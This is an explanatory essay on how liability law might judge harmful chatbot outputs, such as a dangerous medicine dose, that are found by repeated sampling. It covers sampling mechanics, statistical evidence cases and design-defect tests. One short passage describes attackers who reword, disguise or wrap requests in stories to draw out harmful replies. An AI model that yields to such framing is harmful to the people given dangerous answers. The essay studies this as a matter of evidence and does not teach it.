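# How liability law should judge harmful outputs found by repeated sampling

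## Repeated sampling and what product liability asks

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Repeated sampling means sending a model the same prompt many times and recording each reply. Because the replies vary, a tester can sometimes get a dangerous one that most users would never see. Product liability law makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes. U.S. courts have begun to hear product liability suits about chatbots, so they may soon have to decide what a failure found by repeated sampling proves about the product.

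### Why one question gets many answers

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token, usually using a pseudo-random number, and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

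In their worked example, a customer-service program chooses among four next steps with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The program takes the least likely step, denying the customer's request, in about one run in fifty. Temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the conversion, changes these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of a denial falls to about 0.1%, and at 2 it rises to 7.9%. Changing the temperature does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature and can also restrict the draw to the few most likely tokens.

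Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token every time, but a public chatbot's answers to the same prompt can still vary. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main reason is that a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. A repeatable answer also may not be safe, because if the highest-scoring reply is wrong, every user gets it.

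*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term "elicitation probability", written *p* below, for the chance that one output sampled from a given prompt shows a specified behaviour. A tester estimates *p* by drawing many outputs and calculating the share that show the behaviour. The result depends on the prompt, the model, its settings and how the behaviour is defined. If the behaviour is recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, for example, someone has to decide how large an error makes a dose dangerous.

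Larsen (2025) shows in *The Instability of Safety* how much *p* differs between prompts. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew different verdicts (refusal, partial help or compliance) across the 20 runs. Verdicts varied a great deal for requests for copyrighted text but hardly at all for requests about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the language model that Larsen used to label the replies, and the percentages may not carry over to today's much larger models. Still, a tester who takes one sample per prompt can record a refusal where the next user would get help, or the reverse.

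### A dangerous dose once in 10,000

Suppose people ask a chatbot, always in the same words, for the largest safe daily dose of a certain medicine for an adult. On average, 9,999 of every 10,000 sampled replies are correct or harmless, and one contains a figure high enough to injure. The elicitation probability is therefore *p* = 0.0001.

The numbers are invented, but real chatbots' answers also vary when a prompt is repeated. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. Each investigator also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times, using a new browser session each time. The recommended daily dose sometimes stayed the same and sometimes varied by as much as 1,000% of the lowest figure. These were hard cases, on which experts often give a range of doses, and newer models have since replaced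 those tested in mid-2025. Three repeats are also too few to measure a rate as low as one in 10,000.

The chance of meeting the dangerous figure at least once is easiest to find from its opposite. One sample is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probabilities multiply, so all *n* samples are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one harmful output is whatever remains:

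1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 1 in 10,000 this gives:

| Attempts (*n*) | Chance of at least one dangerous figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The chatbot is the same in every row, and only the number of attempts differs. If harmful outputs occur at a rate of one in 10,000, more than a third of testers who made 10,000 attempts would find no harmful output.

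The attempts must be independent, so each needs a fresh conversation and its own random draw. Asking again within the same conversation changes the prompt, because the model then computes its scores from the earlier exchange as well. Reusing the same random seed under identical conditions produces the same reply, so the repeats count as one attempt. If the maker updates the model partway through the test, the results come from two different products.

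### Three situations behind "found after N attempts"

If a tester resamples one prompt, all N attempts share the same *p*, so the formula applies directly and the results give an estimate of *p* for that prompt. The results don't measure the query distribution, meaning how often people send each kind of prompt. A tiny *p* on a popular question can therefore lead to many more injuries than a high *p* on a question nobody asks.

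Attackers instead reword the request, disguise it or wrap it in a story, and they keep whatever seems to work. Each version has its own elicitation probability, and attackers choose the next one based on the last result, so N measures the effort of a search and cannot serve as the denominator of a failure rate. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledged that real ones may. They also warned that deliberate optimisation can turn up behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. Peter Henderson noted in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that a developer could argue that elaborate prompt engineering breaks the causal link between the model and the harm.

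Finally, N may be a number of people. If 10,000 patients each ask the dose question once, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63.2%, the same as for the lone tester. But the patients aren't looking for a failure. Each runs a one in 10,000 risk, and any dangerous figure reaches someone who might act on it. Jones and colleagues pointed out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A per-query risk too small to show up in testing can therefore produce a steady supply of harmful answers in deployment.

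### What a plaintiff has to prove

American courts mostly work with three kinds of product defect, set out in the products liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. A Restatement summarizes judge-made law. It doesn't bind courts, but many give it weight. According to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, courts have widely adopted the three categories, although the Restatement's definition of a design defect remains controversial. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints the definitions.

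A manufacturing defect exists when a product "departs from its intended design", such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a hairline crack. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every item made to that plan has it. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that omitting this alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Some courts instead ask how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be.

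A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. A plaintiff in the dose chatbot case might argue that the maker should have warned users that answers can vary and told them to check the figure against the packet.

Besides a defect, the plaintiff must prove harm and show that the defect caused it. A tester who obtains the dangerous figure on attempt 7,312 but does not act on it has suffered no injury and has no claim. The tester's log can still serve as evidence in somebody else's case. A poisoned patient who saved the conversation can already show which figure the chatbot gave. That patient can use the log as evidence of defect, because it bears on how often the error occurs and whether the maker could have found and fixed it. A patient with no record is in a much weaker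 position, because the log shows that the chatbot can produce such a figure but also that any one user very probably did not receive it.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes how courts relax the plaintiff's burden of proving causation when ordinary proof would be very hard to find. In failure-to-warn cases, for instance, they may presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning. The paper also cautions that the law has not settled whether AI models count as "products", although a federal trial court has treated one chatbot as a product. If models are not products, plaintiffs must rely on other claims, chiefly negligence, which requires proof that the maker failed to take reasonable care.

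In most civil cases, the plaintiff must prove each disputed fact by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. This 50% threshold applies to the fact in dispute, so an elicitation probability of 0.01% does not by itself defeat a claim. A court can be almost certain that a chatbot fails once in 10,000 times, and can then judge that rate unacceptable. The 63.2% in the table is the chance that 10,000 attempts produce at least one harmful output, given an assumed *p*. Although it exceeds 50%, it does not satisfy the standard of proof, because it is neither the probability that the chatbot is defective nor the probability that it injured this patient.

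### One bad item or a bad design?

A dangerous dose figure seems similar to the cracked bottle. The maker wanted correct figures, and nearly all of them were correct, but one was not. If a court treats the single answer as the item and the correct answer as the intended design, the wrong figure is a manufacturing defect. This would favour the injured user, who would need no evidence about failure rates, testing or the cost of improvements. A maker who had tested the chatbot a million times would be as liable as one who had never tested it, and the size of *p* would affect only how often the maker had to pay.

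The cracked bottle is an imperfect comparison, however, because no copy of the chatbot differs from the others. A cracked bottle is physically different from its neighbours, and an inspector could in principle pull it off the line. With the chatbot, every user's question goes to the same weights under the same settings, and the patient who received the dangerous figure would almost certainly have received a safe one by asking again. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) traces manufacturing defects to a departure from the normal manufacturing process, and contrasts them with design defects, which affect every product sold. In the dose example, the model computed its scores, softmax converted them and the decoder made its draw, all as normal. Every copy had the same one-in-10,000 chance of giving a dangerous figure from the start.

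Calling the error a design defect makes *p* central to the case. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff would have to identify a feasible change that lowers the risk at acceptable cost, which usually means expert witnesses and access to the maker's records. Such changes exist. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* reports that in simulated cases of dosing with tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, stricter instructions to the model raised the share of identical outputs from 77.3% to 86.7% of 211 repeated cases. Serious errors fell to 1%, still a hundred times the rate in the dose example. Lowering the temperature is a less certain remedy. In Larsen's tests it made the models more consistent, but compliance with harmful requests was lowest at the highest temperature, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

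Writing about legal research software, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) go further in *When the Tool Breaks*, arguing that choosing a randomly sampling model for high-stakes work is itself a design defect if there is a feasible alternative that fabricates nothing. The argument fits the dose question fairly well, because a program could look up the official limit in a table and return the same figure every time. It is weaker for open-ended questions, which no table can answer.

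Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, makes a respectable argument that the Restatement's own wording pushes AI failures back towards strict liability. The designer of an airbag specifies the physical conditions under which it should inflate. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is hurt anyway, it has not departed from its design. AI developers, by contrast, tend to state their safety measures as outcomes, such as filtering harmful content. Every harmful output then departs from what the developer intended, however careful the work and however unavoidable the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for adding safety measures. The paper proposes asking instead whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, given an adequate warning about the remaining dangers.

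How a court resolves the disagreement depends on what it takes the "intended design" to be. If the design is the goal of never giving a dangerous dose, one bad sample is enough to show a departure from it. If the design is the weights and settings that the maker chose to release, the same sample conforms to it, and the question becomes whether the design was good enough. The second reading fits how these systems work better, since the copy that failed is identical to the copies that did not. But it also places a much heavier burden on an injured user, and a court that found the burden unfair would have a reason to prefer the first. Lawyers at the firm McCarter & English point out that nobody can inspect a model against its design specification, so people judge it by the accuracy of its output, which makes sampling the main source of evidence under either reading.

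### Five questions for every case

Evidence from repeated trials is much older than chatbots, and the same five questions help interpret it whether the product is a car, a vaccine or a language model.

1. Who drew the samples? A maker's own testers, an opponent preparing a lawsuit and ordinary users have different reasons to search and different reasons to stop. They also differ in which results they keep.

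2. From which query distribution did the samples come? Ten thousand copies of one plain question about a dose measure something different from ten thousand attempts to trick the chatbot, and neither need resemble what patients actually type.

3. How many samples were there, counting the harmless ones? One dangerous figure in 100 attempts and one in 100,000 suggest very different values of *p*, and a single failure leaves a wide margin of error around either.

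4. What was the stopping rule? A tester who stops at the first failure will always finish with exactly one failure to report. With *p* at one in 10,000, about one such tester in ten would succeed within the first 1,000 attempts and could then report a failure rate at least ten times too high.

5. What did the party relying on the samples have to prove? One sample can establish that the chatbot is capable of giving a dangerous figure. Proving a rate takes many samples, and proving that a particular patient received the figure takes evidence about that patient's conversation.

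## Smith v. Rapid Transit: can a frequency prove a case?

At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She swerved to the right and hit a parked car. The bus did not stop, and she could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a licence to run a bus line on that street.

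In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc.* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set out Smith's evidence. Another bus line served Winthrop, but not Main Street. Rapid Transit's timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip along Main Street, so one of its buses should have been heading towards her at the time. The company conceded that if the bus was its own, a jury could decide whether the driver had been negligent. The trial judge nevertheless directed a verdict for the company, which took the decision away from the jury, and the state's highest court agreed.

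The court reasoned that a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. At most, it wrote, "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, and that was not enough. It used an example from an earlier case, that even if coloured cars outnumber black ones among this year's models, a court cannot find that a car nobody has described is coloured. A preponderance of the evidence requires "actual belief" in the fact, based on the evidence.

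Nobody had counted the private buses, so the court had no percentage to accept or reject. A lawyer can therefore read the case narrowly, as a ruling about thin evidence. But the case is famous for raising the harder question of whether a reliable percentage would have made any difference.

### An 80% chance that may not be enough

Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 80 of a town's 100 buses and the Grey Bus Company runs the other 20. One night a carelessly driven bus injures a pedestrian, and no witness sees its colour. Everyone accepts the figures and nobody has any other evidence. According to *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter, the overwhelming majority of American courts would not let the pedestrian win against the Blue Bus Company.

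This is odd, because 80% is well above the civil standard's 50% threshold. If 100 such cases came to court, a verdict for the pedestrian would be right in about 80 of them, so if the pedestrian always lost, about 80 people would get nothing from the company that had injured them.

Courts readily rely on eyewitness testimony even when it is no more reliable than the statistical evidence they usually reject. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases. In one, the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. In the other, a witness identifies the bus as blue, and about 70% of the buses she identifies as blue are blue. The risk of a mistaken verdict is the same in both cases.

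A puzzle devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen makes the refusal easier to understand. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets, so any one spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. Krauss (2020) points out in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that if tickets cost $1, the organisers have lost $501 but could collect $1,000 by suing everyone separately. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* describes a statistician's solution, in which each defendant pays in proportion to the probability that they are liable. If a defendant were 80% likely to be liable for a pedestrian's $1,000 of injuries, the pedestrian would receive $800. With rare exceptions, however, courts award either full damages or nothing.

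Ordinary people seem to share the courts' reluctance to hold a defendant liable on bare statistical evidence, even when it makes liability probable. The psychologist Gary Wells studied this reluctance in experiments published in 1992, and Ross notes in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that it is now known as the Wells effect. In 1996 Edward Wright and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the probability reached 99.9%. That result is a problem for any theory that bare statistics are the wrong kind of evidence however high the probability. But the experiments show only how people judge such cases, not whether they judge them well.

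### What might be missing

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argued that people find frequency evidence inadequate because it lacks a causal link to the event. In her version of the puzzle, Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why she thinks so. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers earlier that evening would also provide a causal link, because it would help explain the accident. So would a second crash four blocks away by a drunk driver in a red cab, since his drunkenness would explain both crashes. The number of red cabs in town has no such link to the accident.

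Thomson accepted that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, but she was concerned about luck. Someone who knows only that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery can be 95% confident that he will lose, but does not *know* it. If Bert does lose, the prediction was right by luck. A jury that blames Red Cab because it has the most taxis is in a similar position. Thomson had considerable sympathy with the view that imposing liability in this way is unjust.

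Thomson's account allows some statistical evidence. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial make-up of a company's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the company's figures and its rejection of this applicant, so Thomson counts the figures as evidence about the individual case.

Krauss objects that Thomson never shows why a verdict should have to meet the conditions for knowledge. Thomson herself called it "a very hard question" why a causal link makes people more willing to impose liability. Against a related theory, Krauss observes that under model jury instructions from several federal circuits, jurors decide whether the claim is more likely true than not, rather than whether they know it is true.

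Enoch and colleagues start from what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you would most probably not have held it had it been false. The belief that your lottery ticket has lost is not sensitive if you hold it because the odds were a million to one, since you would believe the same thing had the ticket won. It is sensitive if you hold it because you checked the numbers in a newspaper, since a win would probably have changed your mind. In the bus case, a court that relies on ownership figures would blame the Blue Bus Company even if a grey bus had hit the pedestrian, whereas a witness would probably have reported a grey bus.

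They do not think the law should care about sensitivity for its own sake. Their practical argument concerns incentives. If the rodeo's organisers can win against anyone in the stands, paying for a ticket gives a spectator no more legal protection than climbing the fence. Likewise, the Grey Bus Company would never pay for an accident in which nobody saw the bus's colour.

The argument has less force against the Blue Bus Company. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, notes that the verdict is insensitive only if we take the accident as given. If the blue bus had not hit the pedestrian, most likely no bus would have, and there would have been no lawsuit. So the company would still gain by driving carefully, although it would also pay for its competitor's accidents.

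Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), asks instead whether a mistake would need explaining. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was not, there must be some explanation. She could have lied or hallucinated, or another company's bus could have carried the Blue Bus logo. If 90% of the buses are blue and a grey one caused the accident, no such explanation is needed, because some of the buses are grey. Smith concludes that the testimony gives "normic support" to the claim that the bus was blue, and that the percentage does not.

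This standard captures the difference between the two kinds of evidence well, but it has a serious drawback. Courts have upheld convictions in which the only evidence was a match between the defendant's DNA and material from the crime. Martin Smith acknowledges that his standard would rule these convictions out, however small the chance of a coincidental match. He also discusses *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), in which a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. He doubts that this evidence was purely statistical, and the logo on that particular truck does seem different in kind from a company's share of the traffic.

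### The case for relying on the numbers

For Krauss, the main purpose of a trial is to find out what happened. Anyone who wants a court to disregard accurate evidence has to justify the resulting harm, much of which falls on people who have suffered real injuries. Even if a theory shows that statistics cannot produce knowledge, the injured pedestrian can reasonably ask why that matters if the statistics are the best available guide to the truth.

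Ross argues that philosophers have worried too much about unfairness to the defendant. A rule against bare statistics guarantees that every plaintiff who has no other evidence loses. To test the rule, Ross imagines a route on which only one company runs a regular service and private owners account for one bus in 10,000. The usual theories treat this evidence as no better than evidence that the company has a 65% share of the traffic, which is hard to believe.

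If two companies run 65% and 35% of the buses, Ross would have each pay its share of the damages. The company that didn't cause the accident would wrongly pay 35% or 65%, but either error is smaller than leaving the victim with the whole loss. A company could reduce its share by proving that its safety standards were better than its competitor's. Ross adds that bus companies could easily fit trackers that record each vehicle's location, so a company that chooses not to is partly responsible for the missing evidence.

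The proposal avoids overpayment and gives both companies a reason to be careful. But it makes one company pay for an accident it had no part in, even though that company may have done nothing wrong. It also replaces the all-or-nothing rule that courts now use, so it doesn't show that a 65% share proves the case under that rule.

### Where courts already let statistics count

Statistics have long helped to prove causation in lawsuits over toxic substances, because a disease may appear decades after exposure and doctors often cannot tell by examining the patient what caused it. Sridharan describes how the Texas Supreme Court approached this problem in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). Suppose six in 1,000 people develop a condition without taking a certain drug. If nine in 1,000 people who take the drug develop the condition, the drug accounts for only three of the nine cases, so it probably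 did not cause any particular one. If more than twelve in 1,000 develop it, the drug accounts for more than half of the cases.

This is why lawyers look for a doubling of the risk, although the Texas court recognised that the calculation may be too simple. Plaintiffs must also deal with other plausible causes, so a doctor typically rules out as many as the patient's history allows.

Sridharan argues that the doctor's evidence is still statistical, because it only makes the remaining cause more likely. The doctor would have given the same testimony if one of the very unlikely causes had been the real one. On this view, the theories of Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, and Martin Smith would all exclude evidence that courts accept. One could reply that the doctor considered this particular patient, but Sridharan answers that the bus evidence is also specific to its case, since it concerns buses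 at the scene of the accident.

In other cases, courts have changed what the plaintiff must prove. Ross describes *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos. No one could show medically whose asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. The British judges decided that denying compensation would be a greater injustice than making a negligent employer pay for a disease it might not have caused. In that case and later ones, they allowed a worker to recover damages from any employer that had materially increased the risk.

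The best-known American example is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made the drug her mother took. The court allowed her to proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would then pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the DES her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

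A company with a tenth of the market would therefore pay a tenth of the damages, even though it very probably had not supplied the pills. Justice Richardson objected to this in his dissent. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done. It also thought that negligent companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent plaintiff, and that drug makers could spread it through insurance and prices. The court relaxed the ordinary requirement of proof because it thought it unfair in these circumstances, not because a 10% chance satisfied it.

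### The patient with no transcript

Suppose a patient asks the chatbot for the daily limit of a medicine, takes too much and falls seriously ill. No copy of the conversation survives, and the maker suggests that she misread the packet. A tester's log establishes that the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 replies. Can the patient use that rate to prove that the chatbot gave her the dangerous figure?

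The patient's overdose is evidence that the patient received the dangerous figure, because people who receive such a figure are much more likely to overdose than people who receive a correct one. The log therefore helps the maker less than it first appears to, even though few users receive that figure. As in *Havner*, the useful comparison is between the injuries the product causes and those that would have happened anyway.

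Suppose a million patients ask the question. About 100 receive the dangerous figure, and 50 of them follow it and overdose. The table shows how the chatbot's share of the overdoses depends on how many have other causes. All the numbers are invented.

| Overdoses from the chatbot's figure | Overdoses from other causes | Chatbot's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 200 | 20% |

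The failure rate is one in 10,000 in every row. So even when the rate is far below 50%, there can be a better-than-even chance that the chatbot caused this patient's overdose. But the patient cannot tell from a tester's log which row is right. That would require knowing how often people follow the chatbot's advice and how often they overdose for other reasons.

Even with a reliable figure of 71%, the patient would face the blue-bus problem. The log would be the same if the chatbot had answered her correctly, so a verdict based on it would not be sensitive. It would also need no special explanation if she had misread the packet, since some patients misread them. Thomson's account is more favourable to her. The same flaw in the model would explain both the dangerous replies the tester got and the one she got, much as an intention to discriminate explains both a company's hiring figures and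 one rejection. A bus company's share of the traffic has no such connection to a particular accident. The log is still weak evidence of what happened to her, because the same model also explains all the harmless replies.

*Sindell* would help little because it concerned which company had made the harmful drug. Here the patient knows who made the chatbot but cannot prove that it gave her a harmful answer. Market shares would be more relevant to someone who had saved a dangerous answer but could not tell which chatbot wrote it. The toxic-exposure cases are closer because they too involve a known product, a known injury and several possible causes. But their statistics compare illness in people who were and were not exposed, while a chatbot test counts replies.

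She would probably have some evidence of her own, starting with her memory of the answer. If she remembers being told to take twelve tablets, that could be because the chatbot said so. The log could support her testimony by showing that the chatbot can make such an error. If "twelve tablets" also keeps appearing among the dangerous replies in the log, and she described her memory before seeing the log, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

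Ross's argument about bus trackers may also apply. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually keep records more easily than its users can. If it chose not to keep them, a court might hold the gap in the evidence against the company. The argument is weaker if the company deleted conversations to protect its users' privacy, and weaker still if the patient deleted the conversation herself.

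### When the failure rate is the fact in dispute

Sometimes a party needs to prove only that a model fails at a certain rate. For example, a patient who has a record of the conversation may want to show that the dangerous answer was not a fluke. Courts would decide separately whether that rate makes the chatbot defective, using tests like those in *Barker v. Lull*.

Most objections to bare statistics then no longer apply. The court in the bus case uses a frequency as a substitute for a fact about one bus, whereas here the frequency is the fact it wants to know. Suppose a tester draws 100,000 independent replies to one prompt and finds ten dangerous ones. If the true rate were one in a million, the tester would expect 0.1 dangerous replies and would almost never see ten. The conclusion that the rate is much higher is therefore sensitive to the truth. It also meets Thomson's requirement, since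 the model produced the replies used as evidence about it.

Taken strictly, Martin Smith's test would prevent anyone from proving a failure rate by random sampling, even with an enormous sample. Any random sample can misrepresent the true rate through bad luck, and bad luck needs no more explanation than a lottery win. That seems a good reason to confine the test to the question Smith was addressing, whether a defendant did what the other side alleges.

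A more serious objection is that the patient's rate may differ from the tester's. The tester might have asked, "What is the maximum daily dose for an adult?", while the patient might have described her age, her weight and two other medicines halfway through a long conversation. Larsen's experiments showed that models can respond consistently to some prompts and erratically to others. If the tester's question produces the harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, the patient's could produce it once in ten, or once in a million.

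The bus case has the same weakness. The Blue Bus Company might run 80% of the buses in town but only 30% of those on a particular street after midnight. Thomson dealt with this by supposing that Red Cab admitted its share was the same in the part of town where the accident happened. A patient would need a similar admission from the chatbot's maker, or evidence that the chatbot answers her kind of question much as it answers the tester's.

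Courts sometimes use averages to fill gaps in individual evidence. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), as Krauss describes, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed meat-processing workers who claimed unpaid wages to rely on average times for putting on and taking off protective gear. An average is a reasonable substitute if the workers wear similar gear, but a poor one if some put on an apron and others a full protective suit. Prompts can differ at least as much, so an average across them can be a poor substitute too.

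The best remedy is to test the patient's own prompt, if she still has it, with the same earlier conversation, model version and settings. If 6,000 of 10,000 replies contain the dangerous figure, that frequency still cannot rule out that she received one of the safe replies. But it is much better evidence than a 60% share of the buses, because the same model answered the same words. A court that rejected it would need a stronger reason than the one in *Smith*. If the maker has withdrawn that version, or the patient remembers only roughly what she typed, the two sides will have to argue over which substitute is close enough.

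Proving a rate is therefore different from proving an individual injury, and drawing a conclusion about the patient's conversation from the tester's rate requires further evidence. Sampling the tester's prompt ten million more times would measure its rate more precisely but would not provide that evidence.

### What a saved transcript changes

A transcript helps the patient in roughly the way a clear photograph of the bus would have helped Betty Smith. If the chatbot had given the patient a safe figure, the transcript would show it. If a genuine-looking transcript is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as editing or forgery, and the maker may be able to check the transcript against its own records. The transcript therefore meets the requirements set by Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, and Martin Smith.

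The low failure rate is then a weak argument against her. Long odds are a reason to doubt someone who only says she won the lottery, but not someone who produces the winning ticket. She still has to prove that she followed the figure and that the overdose caused her illness, and liability also requires that the product was defective.

The transcript should date from before the patient took the medicine. If she returned to the chatbot after leaving hospital and repeated her question until the dangerous figure appeared, she has only repeated the tester's sampling and still has no record of the answer she originally received. The transcript should also include the whole conversation, since an earlier message may have changed the question and a later one may have corrected the dose.

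## Barker v. Lull: the tests for a defective design

In August 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a machine like a tall forklift, on a University of California building site in Santa Cruz. He had driven it only a few times. The regular operator had called in sick, and later testified that the lifts planned for that day frightened him because the ground was too steep for the machine. As Barker raised lumber towards the second storey, the load seemed to tip, and his co-workers shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him.

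Barker sued Lull Engineering, the loader's maker. His experts testified that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. Lull's experts replied that a loader on suitable ground needed no outriggers, and that a seat belt could keep the driver from getting out in an emergency. The trial judge told the jurors to find a design defect only if the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The jury found for the defendants, ten votes to two.

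The Supreme Court of California overturned the verdict. Acting Chief Justice Tobriner's opinion in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978) gives a plaintiff two ways to establish a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff must prove that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which the court called risk-benefit, the plaintiff has to prove only that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what cost and drawbacks it would have had.

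Tobriner put this burden on the maker because the maker has most of the evidence about feasibility and cost. The rule matters most when that evidence is poor. If a patient in California proved that a chatbot's design led to her overdose, and the jurors could not decide whether a safer design was worth having, the maker would lose.

The court treated ordinary expectations as a minimum, so a product that meets them can still fail the risk-utility test. A maker cannot avoid liability by showing that everyone knew the product was dangerous. The same court had earlier held that a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole.

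### What users expect of a chatbot

Sixteen years after *Barker*, the court limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994). Terri Soule had broken both ankles when another car skidded into her Camaro. She blamed a wheel that came loose and pushed the floor up into her feet, while General Motors blamed the force of the collision. Justice Baxter, writing for the court, concluded that the trial judge should not have asked the jury about ordinary expectations, because drivers have no settled idea of how a frame and a wheel bracket should behave in a crash at a particular speed and angle. The court still upheld Soule's $1.65 million award because both sides had argued the case on expert evidence about risks and benefits.

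Baxter reserved the test for failures that jurors can recognize as defects from everyday experience alone. For example, drivers expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight. If a car's design makes it do so, the jury can find the design defective on that basis, and the maker may not use expert evidence to argue that the design was a good compromise.

The stoplight example suggests that an ordinary user can know that chatbots make mistakes and still expect a plain question about a common medicine not to produce a dose that puts them in hospital. Few drivers believe that no car has ever exploded at a stoplight, yet they all drive as if theirs will not. If a jury took this view of chatbots, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would be no defence.

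Two California appeal cases that Baxter discusses reached different results. In 1985 a court approved the consumer-expectations test for a woman who had developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons before the public knew of the danger, even though the syndrome is rare. A year later, a woman whose breast implant had failed lost her case. She had believed that implants lasted a lifetime, but her surgeon and another expert testified that patients should expect some to fail.

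A chatbot's maker would rely on the implant case and on any notice warning users that replies can be wrong. A general notice is weak evidence, though, because users would not learn from it that the mistake might be a dangerous overdose. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot predict how AI systems will fail, partly because fluent language leads them to assume human-like judgement. Developers, by contrast, know to expect strange behaviour. If Rane is right, users' trust is a predictable result of how the product works, and a maker would have difficulty arguing that it is unreasonable.

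The plain dose question therefore fits the consumer-expectations test fairly well. A question from a patient with failing kidneys who takes two other medicines does not, and is closer to the wheel bracket in Soule, because ordinary users don't know how accurately any source could answer it.

The evidence the patient can use also depends on the state where she sues. In California, experts generally may not tell jurors what ordinary consumers expect. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, describes a different approach in Nevada. In 2017, the state's supreme court allowed expert evidence about the strength of a vehicle's roof to help jurors decide whether it had protected people less well than a reasonable consumer would expect. A patient in Nevada could probably use a tester's failure rate in the same way. In California, the more a patient's case depended on expert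 argument about how accurate a chatbot should be, the more likely the judge would be to limit her to the risk-utility test.

### Naming a safer design

Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, has no separate consumer expectations test. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* explains that consumer expectations are instead one of many factors in weighing risk against utility. Unlike *Barker*, the section requires the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

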